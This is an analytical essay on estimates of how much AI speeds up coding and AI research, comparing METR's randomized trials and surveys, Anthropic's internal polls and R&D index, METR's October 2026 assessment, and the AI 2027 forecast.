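The most direct test of how AI affects programmers' speed is to randomize when they may use it. METR has run two such trials with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed their planned tasks, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long each took. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had saved them time, and their estimates of its effect were off by about 40 percentage points.

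The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones needed 4% less. These reductions correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 (1/0.82) and 1.04 (1/0.96). Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR thinks the true speedup was larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were often missing from the trial. Some developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and him twenty, so the trial missed some tenfold speedups. Another developer finished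 none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long a single task had taken.

The second trial is therefore most useful as a rough lower limit for late 2025. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as a lower limit in his estimate of current coding uplift. Later models are much stronger, but METR is redesigning the experiment because fewer and fewer developers will agree to work without them.

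### Why people report much larger gains

Surveys give much higher estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent thought their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

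AI can increase the speed of work more than its value, because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. Suppose an engineer spends six hours of an eight-hour day on work that AI does not speed up, and two hours getting AI to build dashboards and tools that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 26 hours instead of eight, so her speed uplift is 3.25. But she would never have spent 20 hours on the dashboards and tools. If they are worth as much as three hours of her ordinary work, she has produced nine hours' worth of value instead of eight, so her value uplift is only about 1.1.

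This also explains much of the gap between trials and self-reports. In a trial, developers tend to submit tasks they are willing to do with or without AI, which leaves out some of the best uses of AI. When they describe their own work, they include tasks they chose because AI does them well. Trials therefore probably underestimate the speedup, and self-reports of speed probably overestimate it.

People also misjudge their own gains. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the survey's measures of value. METR could look at public work from two of the seven, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may be better calibrated, or they may give that trial too much weight. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts could also be overrepresented.

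Transcripts of coding sessions let researchers estimate time savings without relying on people's memory. In January 2026, METR used such transcripts to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff had saved on tasks they did with Claude Code. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true uplift because they cover only tasks for which people had chosen to use the agent.

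### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Surveys at Anthropic cover people closer to those whose speed matters for the forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, the coding uplift staff reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026. In informal Slack polls that October, staff using the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

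METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR found that the results gave little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and how they were framed. The surveys published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the later one for Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people, so a trend across these surveys is partly a comparison of different groups of staff.

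| Evidence | Who and when | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | Experienced open-source developers, early 2025 | 0.84 in speed |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 people, from August 2025 | 1.2 in speed |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 people, from August 2025 | 1.04 in speed |
| Session transcripts | 7 METR staff, January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 in speed, on tasks done with an agent |
| Survey of technical workers | 349 people, early 2026 | 3 in speed, 1.4 to 2 in value |
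| Anthropic staff survey | April 2026 | 4, self-reported |
| Anthropic Slack polls | October 2026 | About 12, self-reported |

### How far coding uplift is from full automation

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began using coding uplift to forecast the automated coder. The simple version of the forecast assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and uplift at the automated coder milestone at 20, so the added part has to double about 4.2 times to grow from 1 to 19. The project's fuller model gives a median uplift of 32 at the milestone, which would take just under five doublings.

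Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of five months. At that rate, 4.2 doublings take 21 months and end in the spring of 2028. Anthropic's surveys alone imply a faster pace. The uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, or about 3.6 doublings. The project lengthened the resulting two-month doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was unusually far above the earlier trend. METR's survey implies a slower pace than Kokotajlo's estimate. The median respondent remembered an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025 and reported 2 a year later, so the part above 1 doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the milestone would come in early 2029. The same people expected an uplift of only 2.5 by March 2027, which would be slower still.

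The project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their gains, but argues that a constant bias would not affect the doubling time. If people always reported three times the true gain, the true gain would still have grown twelvefold. But METR's explanation of the bias gives reason to doubt that it is constant. As AI gets better at work that people would otherwise have skipped, they do more of it, so their reported speed rises faster than the value of what they produce.

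A more basic objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project blog, was that speeding up human coders, by however much, does not show that AI could work without them. A programmer may plan a component and hand it to an agent, but a manager without programmers would need the agent to do the planning too. The reply was that AI is continuously taking over more of the work, so the speedup is a fair guide to how close AI is to doing all of it.

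The reply is more plausible than it first looks because, to reach the milestone, AI alone only has to match human coders working without AI. If people and AI together are 20 times as productive as people alone, AI can lose 95% of that output when the people leave and still qualify. It would fail only if the remaining human contribution was almost indispensable. The reader thought that this could happen, with top coders going far past an uplift of 32 before any manager was ready to turn to AI first.

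### From faster coding to faster research

Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so the gain in research labour is smaller than the gain in coding. If writing code takes half of a team's time, even instant coding can at most double the team's output until people find other uses for the time saved. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026.

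According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into this limit: Claude produces code faster than people can check it, so human review now holds up the work. The 80% in the title is weak evidence of a speedup. AI could write four fifths of a company's code without making the company any faster, if people spent as long checking that code as they used to spend writing it.

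Even when AI increases all research labour, research speeds up by less, because experiments still need chips. If labour and experiment compute are weighted equally and the elasticity of substitution is 0.8, multiplying labour by 1.7 makes research about 1.3 times as fast. That is at the top of the range Greenblatt expected for 2026, a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3, which Mowshowitz cites in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as an estimate that proved too low.

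In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic counts as Claude leading the work, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

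Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

A share of work is hard to turn into a speedup. If the 26% had taken people no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the same staff could have done 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much. The true gain from those tasks is smaller because people have to supervise them, though AI help with the other tasks adds to the total. The index may also include work that nobody would have done without AI, which also inflates reports of speed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI-generated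 work is risky. Still, the rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for small rating errors to explain, so Claude's role clearly grew a great deal in six months.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far measures how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR found that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

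After accounting for uncertainties, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this figure very uncertain.

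The result depends partly on unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in its later report on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had trained since then.

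A speedup of 1.9 in overall progress implies a research uplift of about 2.4 if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, computing power grew as before, and software accounts for half of normal progress, as AI 2027 roughly estimates. AI would then have raised the overall pace from 1 to about 1.7, and software progress would have had to become 2.4 times as fast to produce that increase. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives a research uplift between 1.5 and 4.2. These figures are lower if software accounts for more than half of normal progress.

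METR also gave reasons why the acceleration might be smaller than it looks. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on these may be faster than on other tasks. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. But the estimate is an average over a year in which Anthropic's models kept improving, so the uplift at the end of the year could well have been higher.

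Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that most of the evidence behind the conclusions was removed. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had some commercial interest in appearing to make fast progress.

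Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speedup could show competitors how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

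METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would become a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months. This counts against the view that scarce chips are already stopping AI from speeding up research. But it is weak evidence about a takeoff, in which coding labour could grow far more than it did in 2026. METR also has little confidence in this part of its findings, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

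### Whether AI contributes new ideas

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary of the findings, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. When AI is used as an assistant, the speedup comes from people pursuing their own ideas faster.

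AI already does very well on research problems with a clear score. The Next Web reports that nine Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap on one such problem, while two human researchers closed 23%. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* also tests AI on tasks with clear scores. Agents can try many approaches to these tasks and keep whatever raises the score, which is harder when nobody has worked out what to measure.

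AI agents have done less well on more open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, in both cases the agents could do the coding for a project but failed at the research, and an AI could meet the definition of an automated coder with the same limitation.

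Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar divide. Claude does well on experiments that someone else has specified, but its judgement still has large gaps when it has to choose goals in engineering or research. The company compares this with an employee's career, which starts with tasks that others define and progresses to deciding which problems are worth solving.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work. The company is aiming for a full AI researcher by March 2028. The writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's claim and Naam's reading could both be right if agents have become much better at assignments with clear instructions but no better at the rest of the job.

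None of the speed measures distinguishes a new learning method from hundreds of small improvements to old ones. A company could double its pace by tuning its training code, cleaning its data and running more experiments, even if AI never proposed a different way for models to learn. Patel can therefore accept METR's result and still doubt whether such models could discover continual learning, although his critics can reply that human researchers are now testing their own ideas faster.

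### How reality compares with AI 2027

The AI Futures Project grades the AI 2027 scenario by comparing how far each measure has moved with how far it moves in the scenario over the same period. At the start of 2026, it judged that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August it had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

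The accuracy of the scenario's predictions varies a lot. AI company revenue had moved ahead of the scenario, and the chapter on early 2026, which features coding automation, was fairly accurate. The next chapter was less accurate, since China's government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects as the scenario describes.

Research uplift had by far the lowest grade in the first assessment, at 17%, and was still much further behind than the other measures in August. The forecasters explained the low figure in comments on a Second Thoughts essay. After writing the scenario, they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for the scenario's start, even though uplift had risen about as steeply as they expected. They added that nobody can observe uplift directly,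 so the grade compares two educated guesses.

Revenue and benchmark scores can stay on schedule even if AI speeds up research less than the scenario assumed. That shortfall matters for the forecast because the speedup is what would bring continual learning sooner.

METR's assessment, published after these grades, is more favorable to the scenario. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Mowshowitz thinks METR's result puts Anthropic several months ahead of that schedule. But an uplift of 2.4 in October 2026 looks closer to on schedule, and an uplift of 1.5, the low end of METR's range, would put Anthropic behind.

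### From today's uplift to the uplift at full coding automation

The AI Futures Project's figures put coding uplift at the automated coder milestone at 20 to 32 times. If all research labour became that much more productive, research would be only roughly 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast, again assuming equal weights and an elasticity of 0.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland's starting value of 5 was for the superhuman coder, which is a stronger milestone. At a constant 3.4 to 3.9, the eight human-only years of work in the opening case would take a little over two years. They would take longer if the uplift applied only to the coding part of research labour.

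The speedup at Anthropic suggests this may be too pessimistic. By the same formula, Greenblatt's labour uplift of 1.7 should have made software progress 1.3 times as fast, and even the fourfold gain that staff reported in April should have made it only 1.9 times as fast. The central estimate from METR's data is 2.4, which would require a labour uplift of nearly 8. Anthropic's staff may be gaining that much from its unreleased models. AI may also be helping them get more out of each experiment, in which case chips limit research less than the formula implies, and the uplift at full coding automation could reach 5 or more.

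Alternatively, the index may overstate how much research has sped up, because it measures the well-specified tasks that companies find easiest to improve on. Learning a job over several months is much harder to specify and score, so work on continual learning may have sped up by less than 2.4 times.
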